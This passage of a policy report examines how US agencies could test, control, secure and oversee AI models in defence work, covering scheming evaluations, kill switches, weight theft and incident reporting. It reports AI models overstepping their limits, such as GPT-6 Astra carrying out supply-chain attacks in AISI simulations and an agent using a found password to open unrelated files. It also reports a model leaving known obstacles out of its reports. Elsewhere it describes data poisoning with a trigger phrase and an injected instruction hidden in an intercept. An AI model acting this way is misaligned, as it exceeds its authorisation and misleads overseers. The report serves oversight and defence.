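Agencies would run both sets during developmental testing and again during operational testing. They would begin with unclassified, low-stakes work, such as document automation, and gradually move to more sensitive tasks. If a worrying behaviour appeared during operational testing, testers would send it back to the laboratory for investigation.

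The most useful part of the proposal is that agencies would write down their expectations before testing. The department's existing Test and Evaluation Master Plans would list the tests, the number of trials, the testers' access to the model and an acceptable failure rate for each use. This would prevent an official who wants a model from waiting for the results and then deciding that its failure rate was acceptable.

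Pistillo and Stix say the acceptable rate could be zero for uses such as warfighting, but no finite number of clean trials can establish a rate of zero. An agency could require zero failures in 3,000 trials. A model can meet that requirement, but doing so would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, and suggest using the rates to identify what is clearly unacceptable.

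The Defense Department could start testing before any official guidance exists. Its 2025 deals with four developers were prototype agreements, which can lead to larger production contracts once the supplier meets agreed "success metrics". The department could include test results among those metrics and withhold the production contract from a model that fails. Failing a test would then have consequences, which is particularly important for custom models that outside researchers will never see.

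Apollo runs such evaluations, so it would probably benefit if agencies adopted the plan. The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests. A model with no hidden goals may still leave a name out of a summary because the transliteration was unusual, and scheming evaluations would not detect this error. Pistillo and Stix admit that no test can positively establish reliability and describe theirs as a background check.

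### How much models differ

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would stay within the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect real systems (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Testers looked for supply chain attacks, which compromise software that other people will install. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so it could see what Astra would attempt.

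Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then specified which local systems the model was allowed to access and prohibited everything else, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A busy officer could easily give a model the same vague reply.

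AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, since the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. That could make the figures too high or too low. A model might behave more carefully when it detects a test, or less carefully because it can tell that nobody will get hurt.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also argues, from a much larger set of simulated internal tasks, that Astra stays within scope better than Sol.

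| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI simulations, September | Completed supply chain attacks | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| AISI cyber evaluations, July | Attempts to cheat by out-of-scope or prohibited actions | No figure | 12.6% of tests |
| OpenAI scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI internal tasks | Flagged behaviour in 54,218 tasks | 34 flags | 73 flags |

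Sol's rate is therefore 6.3%, 12.6% or 48%, depending on the test, and far below 1% on OpenAI's internal tasks. These figures could all be accurate, because the tests gave the models different tasks and counted different acts, and the July figure includes attempts as well as successes. But an agency that asked which model was more likely to exceed its orders would get one answer from AISI and the opposite from OpenAI. A standard would have to specify the scenario, the safeguards and the definition of an out-of-scope action before anyone could compare suppliers on this point.

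In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision suggests that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but other developers might have released the same model. The statement gave no failure rate or threshold, so an agency could not tell from it how far the model had fallen short.

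Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A newer model can be more capable but still worse on the measure an agency cares about most. An analyst, for example, could receive a confident summary of forty messages that does not mention that the model could not read six of them.

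Fewer comparisons exist between developers. In the incident AISI investigated this summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These are counts, not rates, and one persistent run can add several actions to a model's total. AISI also cautions that its own design choices contributed to the incident to some degree.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, compared models in a setting closer to military decisions. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models behaved differently from one another, and the conditions of the game mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none of its open-ended games, but it escalated much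 more readily in games with a deadline and won three-quarters of them.

Payne's games are weak evidence about what any current model would do in a command post, because the sample is small, the models are now old, and no government proposes to let a chatbot manage a nuclear crisis. They are better evidence about testing, because an evaluator who had tried GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged it.

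### What the government tests before release

The United States government already tests frontier models before the public can use them. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover research and testing after release.

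Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated the earlier agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024.

These five developers do not match the Defense Department's list of suppliers. They include Anthropic, whose products the department was removing at the time, but not NVIDIA or Reflection, whose open models it had approved for classified networks four days earlier.

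The other scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June. It directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

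Developers may not know in advance whether the order will cover their model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay secret but wants the government to publish the categories of capability that trigger a review. She cites the precedent of export control, where officials have long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping their assessment methods classified. She also reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order. If so, the instruction did not stop all publication, since AISI released a joint assessment with CAISI of the open model Kimi K3 in July.

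### Capability tests and the analyst's desk

The analyst's agency could not learn from either scheme how well a model summarises intercepts. The executive order's benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack, and a model's score, whether low or high, does not show whether it will omit names from a summary. CAISI's evaluations are broader, but testing a version with its safeguards removed cannot show how often the deployed version will refuse a legitimate request.

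CAISI could come closer, since it already has access to the models, classified facilities and evaluators from other agencies. An intelligence agency could give CAISI a few hundred realistic tasks to run on each developer's model with the usual safeguards in place. The May announcement includes no commitment to do this. Even if CAISI did this, the agency would have to repeat the test with its own documents and standing instructions.

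De Mooy points out that government reviews examine one model at a time, while many of the risks come from systems in which several models share data and call on other software. Even if Gemini passes a review, for example, an agent built on it may still open files it shouldn't. She wants reviewers to examine which tools and data a system can reach, and whoever assembles the system to be held accountable. GenAI.mil has more than 100,000 agents, too many to test individually, but an agency could test the few that handle sensitive data and restrict what the others can reach.

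The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for independent assessment of models. Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps to set the benchmark and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for government sponsors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services.

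The Federation of American Scientists argues that these centres have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for money. That is an advantage over a test that the developer pays for or can edit. However, the centres depend on government sponsors, including the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, so they would be less independent of the agency whose benchmark they were checking than of OpenAI. The proposal would also add time and cost, although the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

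It also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access by August under rules that outsiders could not see. Published criteria would make access fairer but not show whether a model is reliable. The assessors could provide some evidence of reliability if the department gave them mission tasks as well as cyber benchmarks.

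Congress has already ordered an assessment framework closer to what the analyst needs. Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Secretary to set up a cross-functional team for AI model assessment and oversight by 1 June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to produce the framework for assessing models across the department. Unlike the executive order, the provision is not limited to cyber capabilities, and the next president cannot rescind it.

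The team's framework is due eight months after the test methods that NSPM-11 requires, and different officials are responsible for each. If the framework and the methods differ in how they count errors or out-of-scope actions, suppliers will have to run similar tests twice, and an agency will again have two sets of figures that it cannot compare.

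## Who may change, restrict or switch off a model in service?

A test result applies to one version of a model, so it loses its value if somebody alters that version after the agency has accepted it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The condition "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify", so a strict reader could apply it to modification alone. On that reading, the rule would forbid a company from having any means of switching a system off, even with permission. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, applies the condition to the whole list and sums up the rule as no "kill switches".

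The word "capability" is harder to deal with, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still switch it off after promising never to. The White House memorandum lets agencies comply through "contractual clauses or other means", so its drafters may have thought a promise was enough. The ban also covers every "commercial entity", including the cloud host and the integrator.

Somebody must still be able to stop a model that goes wrong. NSPM-11 requires systems to be controllable, which includes the ability to take corrective action, so the government must hold the power to switch a model off.

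### Where the model runs

An agency can call a model over the developer's own service, as many businesses do. The developer's servers process each request, so the developer can replace the model, tighten a classifier or suspend the account, and the agency may notice only because the answers change. Commercial Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect in real time what Anthropic considers harmful activity and sometimes intervene.

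Alternatively, the developer can give a copy of the model to a cloud host, which runs it in a region reserved for government work. Claude Gov reached the Defense Department roughly this way, and Anthropic could not intervene after delivery or read the department's prompts. This evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public sector, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not rebut it and relied on part of his declaration itself. OpenAI's agreement is a hybrid because OpenAI still runs the classifiers.

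The agency can also hold the weights on its own isolated network. No outside company can then reach the model, but the agency has to supply the hardware, monitoring and staff.

| Who controls | Developer's own service | Government cloud region | Isolated government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Developer | Agency and cloud host, if they must approve each new version | Agency |
| Classifiers | Developer | Varies: OpenAI runs its own, while Claude Gov had none that could block a request | Agency |
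| Monitoring | Developer, within the limits of the contract | Usually the host or agency | Agency |
| Withdrawal | Developer can suspend access at once | Host can disconnect the model; developer can refuse to supply the next version | Developer can only refuse to supply the next version |

On a strict reading of "capability", the first arrangement breaks the ban regardless of the contract's terms. The second removes the developer's switch but leaves the cloud host with one. Only the third clearly complies, and it requires the most work from the agency.

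In March, after reviewing contracts for AI models in sensitive commands, Emil Michael said that if an operator broke the terms of service, the model could "just stop in the middle of an operation", according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. The evidence about Claude Gov indicates that a breach could not have had this effect, because Anthropic would not have known about it and could not have accessed the model. By 24 March, Michael no longer made this claim in his court declarations. A model can still refuse a task because of its training, which was the risk that concerned the D.C. Circuit.

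The government caused the most abrupt loss of service in the dispute. After President Trump's order of 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause funded work that used it. Three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was asking staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it should have done beforehand. A common rule should therefore require plans for losing a model for any reason, including a decision by the president.

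### Fixing a version and replacing it

Such a rule could start by requiring the contract to identify the exact weights, classifiers and standing instructions, which nobody could change without the agency's agreement. Claude's weights already come close to meeting this requirement, since each new version replaces the whole model. Classifiers and instructions are much easier to change, so a rule that covered only the weights would miss the changes most likely to surprise an analyst.

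A fixed version can still contain guardrails the agency does not know about, and Lawfare describes the government's concern that Anthropic might build them into its products. The department's October contract templates would help, although their purpose is to enforce the administration's rules against ideological bias. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask suppliers about training, content moderation, safeguards and other controls on a model's output. A supplier could still deliberately hide a guardrail, but disclosure would give the department a contractual remedy if the department found it.

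The next requirement is notice of changes. GSA issued the final, binding text of its AI clause on 28 September for solicitations from 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists model change notices, exit planning and data portability among the clause's requirements. The clause covers GSA's own purchases of language models, so the Defense Department sets the terms in its own contracts.

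Notice under GSA's clause can fail when the company that signs is an integrator, which is responsible for telling the government about changes to a model it does not control. The clause requires contractors to pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, but the integrator still depends on the developer to tell it about changes. A defence rule could require the developer to notify the agency directly, at the same time as it notifies the integrator.

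Notice of an update is of limited use unless the agency can delay the update until it has retested the model. NSPM-11 requires approval only for a "material modification" and does not define that term. A rule could treat a change as material if it moved a measured error or refusal rate by more than an agreed amount, but those rates would have to be measured after every change. It would be simpler to require notice of every change to the weights, classifiers or instructions, run a short set of standard tasks each time, and order a full retest only if the results changed.

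If an approved update fails in use, the agency needs to roll back to the earlier version. This is quick if that version is still on the network with its old classifiers and instructions, but keeping it there takes up storage and, if it must be ready immediately, computing capacity. On a developer's own service, the agency can return to the old version only if the developer has not retired it.

Escrow protects the government if a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. A third party holds the weights and the software needed to run them, and releases both to the government under conditions agreed in advance. Developers would probably resist, since the weights are their most valuable property. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that contractors keep ownership of their underlying models under the GSA clause. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that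 the Defense Department needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems. Without those rights, an agency with an escrow agreement might be able to run an ageing model but not improve it.

To switch to a different supplier, an agency needs interfaces with a common format for requests and answers, and a second model that officials have already authorised on the same network and tested on the same tasks. A contract with another supplier does not by itself provide these. The agency could send one in twenty real requests to the backup so that staff find its faults before they have to rely on it.

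### A state-owned layer above the models

Wei and Shu use these tools in a design for what they call decision sovereignty. A state has decision sovereignty when it controls which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks reach the models, which version runs, when the system refuses or escalates, what the system logs and who approves the final action. A supplier can weaken that control by imposing refusals and usage terms, changing the version, threatening to withdraw or withholding the reason for a refusal. Habit can weaken it too, because staff who use one model for long enough may begin to treat its limits as their own.

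The design has six layers. If an analyst submits forty intercepted messages, the first layer records where each came from and how reliable the source is. In the second, one or more commercial models write summaries. The third, a state-owned "orchestration" layer, chooses the model, puts the answers into a common format and sends the job elsewhere if a model is unavailable. The fourth applies the agency's own rules on privacy and review. The fifth blocks any consequential action until an authorised person approves it, and the sixth keeps the records needed for an investigation or a rollback.

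This would handle an open refusal well, since the software could pass the messages to another model. It would help less when a model silently leaves a name out of a summary. To catch that, the agency would have to run two models on the same messages and compare the results. That would roughly double the computing, and both models might still make the same mistake.

Wei and Shu give no cost figures, but testing alone would be expensive. Suppose an agency uses models for 20 kinds of task, keeps two suppliers ready and accepts four new versions a year from each. That makes 160 rounds of testing a year. If experts spend 500 hours scoring each round, enough for 3,000 summaries, the agency needs 80,000 hours a year, or about 44 full-time staff. Accepting only one new version a year from each supplier would cut this to 11. Automated scoring would reduce both figures, as would retesting only the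 tasks an update seems to affect.

A common format may also discard whatever one model does better than its rivals. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary that favours using several suppliers, concedes that this makes integration harder and coordination more complex. The government would probably also hire a company to build the orchestration layer, and would then depend on that company instead of a model developer unless it owned the code and had staff who could maintain it.

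The paper also involves a potential conflict of interest, because it presents the public version of a proprietary design called the Energetic Paradigm, and Shu's listed affiliation is an institute of that name. The design's internal methods are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the full version works. But the paper suggests a test that any agency could use without buying anything, which is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. An agency could find out by disconnecting its main model for an afternoon. The full design is probably worth its cost for targeting and intelligence work, but not for routine administration such as leave requests.

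### A flaw found during an operation

Suppose a developer learns from its commercial customers that one version of its model sometimes attributes statements to the wrong speaker when it summarises more than thirty messages at once. An intelligence unit is using that version to follow a kidnapping. The unit produces 500 summaries a day and the flaw affects 2% of them, so ten summaries a day contain misattributed statements.

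If the developer runs the model on its own service, it could act immediately. It would not have time to retrain the model, but it could add an instruction to split long batches of messages, which might stop the errors within the hour. However, the model might then miss a connection between a message in one batch and a reply in another, and nobody would have tested for that. If the developer didn't tell the analysts about the change, they would also keep trusting yesterday's summaries. A change of this size is arguably material, and if so, making it without federal approval would break the NSPM-11 rule.

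Under an approval-first rule, the developer reports the flaw and waits. If officials take ten days to test and approve the fix, the unit produces another 100 wrong summaries. But much of the harm occurs because the analysts don't know about the flaw. Once warned, they can submit twenty messages at a time and recheck earlier work against the originals. An approval-first rule is therefore tolerable if the warning goes out immediately, but very dangerous if the warning also needs approval.

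An emergency procedure agreed in advance would separate the warning from the fix. The developer would have to call a government duty desk within, say, an hour of confirming a serious flaw. The desk would then alert every unit that used the affected version, because a developer that cannot see classified use does not know whom to warn. The commander could then keep using the model with care, return to the previous version, switch to the backup or stop using it for that task. A temporary fix would go through a short test and expire after a week unless it passed a full test.

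The hardest detail is what the system should do when a warning arrives and nobody at the desk answers. If it shuts down automatically, the developer can disable it by sending a warning, a capability that NSPM-11 forbids. If it carries on automatically, it runs with the flaw. The default should depend on the use. A summary could carry a warning banner until an officer responds, while a tool that recommends targets should pause, under a rule that the government has written and can override.

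The emergency procedure is the best of these options, although it requires somebody to be on duty all night. It also differs greatly from the department's published templates. The October guidance gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a notice about apparently biased output, according to MeriTalk. That may be reasonable for a dispute about ideology, but in the kidnapping case a three-week wait would mean about 210 wrong summaries.

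### What the agency gives up

A frozen model keeps its known defects until someone replaces it. It will also make more mistakes if the people it monitors adopt new slang or code words. An attacker who discovers a weakness in the commercial version can wait and use it against the frozen copy.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, but an agency that spends six months approving each version will always have a gap. A fixed version should therefore have an expiry date, after which the agency must retest it against current conditions or replace it.

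Shutting the developer out also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, so its ban on mass surveillance depended on the department's honesty. A developer that runs its own service might notice an official looking up a former partner or tracking thousands of people at once. Secrecy is a good reason to keep prompts away from a company, but if the agency takes over the monitoring, someone independent of the unit that uses the model, such as an inspector general, should still read the logs.

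An agency could still draw on the developer's expertise by bringing in cleared engineers from the company to diagnose a fault, while keeping the authority to install the repair. Anthropic already responded to the department's feedback on each model without supervising the evaluations, and it had clearance for Top Secret work.

Models will remain imperfect substitutes for one another even with common interfaces. Staff tune their prompts to one model, often by trial and error, and another may respond differently to the same prompts. When Michael reviewed the contracts, Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems, so there was no tested substitute to switch to. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available for as long as the switch took, but only with its two restrictions in place. The NSA's continued use of Mythos suggests that at least one agency thought no available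 substitute was good enough.

### Open weights

An agency can avoid much of this dependence by choosing an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that such models give a government more control than a closed service, because no supplier can withdraw weights the government already holds. He also sees an advantage in not depending on a supplier's finances. Federal News Network adds that officials can test open models for bias and make them follow rules of engagement.

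Grogan is right about withdrawal but much too confident about the quality of open models. He claims that they have reached frontier performance, relying partly on a January 2025 comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old, and the strongest closed models were still ahead of the best open ones in autumn 2026. An open model may be good enough for summarising messages, but an agency defending networks against an enemy with a better model may need the closed one.

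Grogan acknowledges that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from Chinese institutions. An American agency could run one on an isolated network, where it could not send data out, but testers might miss behaviour that its makers had trained it to hide. Avoiding that risk leaves a smaller choice of domestic suppliers, such as NVIDIA and Reflection. Either could keep its next model closed, and the agency would then have permanent control of its existing model, but that model would fall behind newer ones.

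Publishing a model's weights has another disadvantage for military users. An enemy can download the same weights the agency uses and practise attacks on them in private for as long as it likes. Retraining the agency's copy would make those attacks less reliable, but the agency would then have to test the new version itself.

Most of the control that Grogan values comes from holding the weights, and an agency can hold them without their being published. It could get similar protection from a closed model by keeping a copy on its own network, with a long licence and the right to modify it. The agency would have to pay for those rights and protect the weights against theft, but it could use a stronger model without giving every adversary a copy.

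## How should models be secured, and what must developers report?

An agency that holds its own copy of a model has to guard it, but a thief can take the same weights from the developer or a cloud host, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected copy. A common standard would have to cover theft by outsiders, disloyal insiders, poisoned training data, the use of a model's answers to copy it, and agents that act outside their task.

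### The threats

Georgetown's CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could steal America's most advanced models and quickly adapt them to its own purposes. Anyone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or test attacks on it in private.

An insider can do the same damage with less effort. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 7 October that an employee with enough access could reveal how the military uses a model, steal its weights or insert a backdoor, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Banks cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. One conviction is weak evidence of how common insider theft is, and in the letter Banks identified no new case at the companies that signed the May agreements.

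Attackers can also contaminate a model's training data. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026) lists misclassification, biased output and hidden vulnerabilities as possible results. For example, an armed group could publish thousands of web pages in which a rare phrase always appears in innocent conversation. A model trained on those pages might rate any intercept containing the phrase as harmless. Three thousand trials would not expose the fault unless at least one included the phrase.

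A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. It opens ordinary accounts, asks millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists "systematic querying" as a risk alongside the copying of weights. Developers have to detect the pattern across accounts, because stronger server security doesn't stop a paying customer from querying the model. An isolated military network is much less exposed because its users have clearances.

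The last threat comes from the model itself. An agent with a coding task might find a password in a log and use it to open unrelated files. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), defines weight theft to include autonomous action by a model.

### How much protection, and how soon

Few companies could afford to defend every model against every attacker, so a standard would need graded levels. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale with five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The lowest level should stop amateurs, the middle one criminal gangs and insiders, and the highest the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

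*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sketches a federal authorization scheme with low, medium and high tiers, based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a failure could do. This works for an agency's own systems, where leave requests need less protection than intercepts, but less well for model weights, because the same weights may be used to process both. If the developer's commercial copy had only medium protection, a spy would steal that copy instead of the one on the secret network.

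The highest level may take years to reach because, according to CSET, developers would have to protect models while large numbers of untrusted people use them. Every server that answers questions needs access to the weights and a connection to the outside. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a million users each receive 100 characters a second, the service sends out 100 megabytes a second, and a leak equal to 1% of that traffic would transfer the whole model in less than 12 days.

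A government network with a few thousand cleared users and one monitored exit could probably reach a high security level sooner. The department could also ask the developer to train separate weights for government and keep them off commercial servers. A thief who broke into the commercial service would then get only a related model, though the two would probably share many weaknesses. CSET wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how companies could reach the highest security levels for the commercial copies. A bill that ExecutiveGov describes would have the NSA write a government-wide playbook on protecting weights and keeping foreign spies out of advanced systems.

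### What Congress has ordered

Congress has already directed the department, in section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Ferraro, the framework covers a model's weights, its source code and the data and methods behind it. It applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the technology, including cloud hosts and integrators. It focuses on the highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want, and the requirements for these must align with the protections for national security systems.

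The framework would apply to contractors through two existing sets of rules. The department must amend its procurement regulations (DFARS) to make contractors follow the framework's practices. It must also add the framework to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for suppliers that handle certain kinds of sensitive government data. This would extend CMMC considerably, because model weights belong to the developer and may be worth stealing even if the company holds no government data.

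Significant procurement rules normally go out for public comment, so industry should be able to comment formally when the department amends DFARS. But the department will have written the framework by then, and developers could contribute more during drafting. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that involving the affected companies makes compliance more likely. The framework's public status is unconfirmed, and contractors have nothing specific to comply with until it is complete. The framework may also overlap with the baseline security practices that NSPM-11 ordered for October.

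The same act bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer or "covered nations", a legal category that includes China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban rules out many of the strongest open models.

Several proposals for the fiscal 2027 act would go further. An amendment from Representative Bynum of Oregon, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would bar the department from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor submits an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a kind of parts list. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, officials could use these lists to find every product built on it. But read literally, the amendment would also cover office software with a minor AI feature.

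*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee draft that would let contractors and Defense Department staff report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include a system operating outside approved guardrails, or one that could foreseeably cause unintended harm. Including staff is sensible because the developer cannot see what its model does on an isolated network.

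Banks and Senator Adam Schiff proposed an amendment on collaboration against adversarial threats and AI security risks. The text in the U.S. Senate record begins by defining the antitrust laws, probably because competitors who share security information could be accused of collusion. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for a vote but outside the bill. None of these proposals is binding unless it is included in a final act. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the authorization and spending bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

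### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Banks and Gillibrand introduced the most detailed reporting proposal, S. 5601, on 29 September. It was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill covers companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

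It is unclear whether the first test covers the four awards of 2025, which were worth "up to" $200 million each, because a company might receive far less than the ceiling. The second test covers large integrators as well as developers. Both tests measure money instead of danger, so a start-up with a $20 million contract for a model that ranks targets would not have to report, while a large company supplying a model for travel forms would.

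The Defense Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations. Covered companies would report how they vet staff, who has access to their model weights and how they prevent theft and tampering. They would also disclose past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that all this information was still accurate and complete.

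Companies would face shorter deadlines for reporting problems. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after discovering that the issue is material. After receiving a 72-hour notice, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

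Suppose a spy copies a model's weights, and the developer notices the unusual network traffic three weeks later. In a second case, a developer's AI agent is writing code for the department and uses a password it found to open a file store outside its task. A monitor detects this after two days, but the developer's engineers take another two weeks to decide that the incident is material.

| Step | Stolen weights | Agent outside its task |
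|---|---|---|
| Event | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Company notices | Day 21 | Day 2 |
| Company decides it is material | Day 21 | Day 16 |
| Report due to the department | Day 24 | Day 23, or day 5 if it is an acute national security risk |
| Secretary's notice to Congress due | Day 31 | Day 12 if it is an acute risk; otherwise none |

In the first case, the thief has had the model for more than three weeks by the time the department hears of it. Officials cannot get the weights back, but they can warn units that an enemy may be practising against the model, and check whether the spy changed anything. How quickly the developer notices the theft matters far more here than the 72 hours.

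The agent's case shows a weakness in the seven-day rule, because the developer decides when an issue becomes material and therefore when the seven days begin. A better rule would require a short preliminary notice within 72 hours of detection and a full report later. Neither deadline replaces the one-hour warning for a flaw found during an operation.

### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires the term, as ExecutiveGov explains. The practices are mainly for developers working with powerful unreleased agents, often with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

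The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit. National Law Review (2026) contrasts this kind of incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Examples of control incidents include an unauthorized payment or message to an outsider. Another category covers near-misses, which presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

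The table applies the practices to the agent with the borrowed password.

| Stage | Practices | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give the agent only the access it needs, and rehearse shutting it down |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Secure monitors | Watch its reasoning and network traffic, and keep the logs out of its reach |
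| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the weights and logs, stop the agent, pause similar agents and cancel the password |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell the owner of the file store, then send details to CAISSI and the NSA |

The advice on recovery addresses a problem peculiar to AI. If an agent misbehaves during training, a poorly designed correction may reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The practices tell developers to design a recovery that avoids both outcomes. They also recommend checking evidence with models from a different family, which makes sense because a model closely related to the faulty agent might make the same mistake.

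The definition leaves out one of the most likely problems for a military user, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Suppose an adversary hides an instruction in one of the analyst's forty intercepts, telling the agent to email its summary to an outside address, and the agent does so. Under the definition, this is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. The distinction is useful for research into why agents misbehave, but investigators may not know for days which kind of incident occurred, so a defence reporting rule should cover both.

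NIST plans further guidance, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that an update to its main incident manual may have one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an AI system may respond differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. They also asked for contracts to set out vendors' duties to notify customers. Such terms could require an integrator such as Palantir to pass a developer's warning on to the agency it supplies.

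### Hugging Face, Australia and other cases

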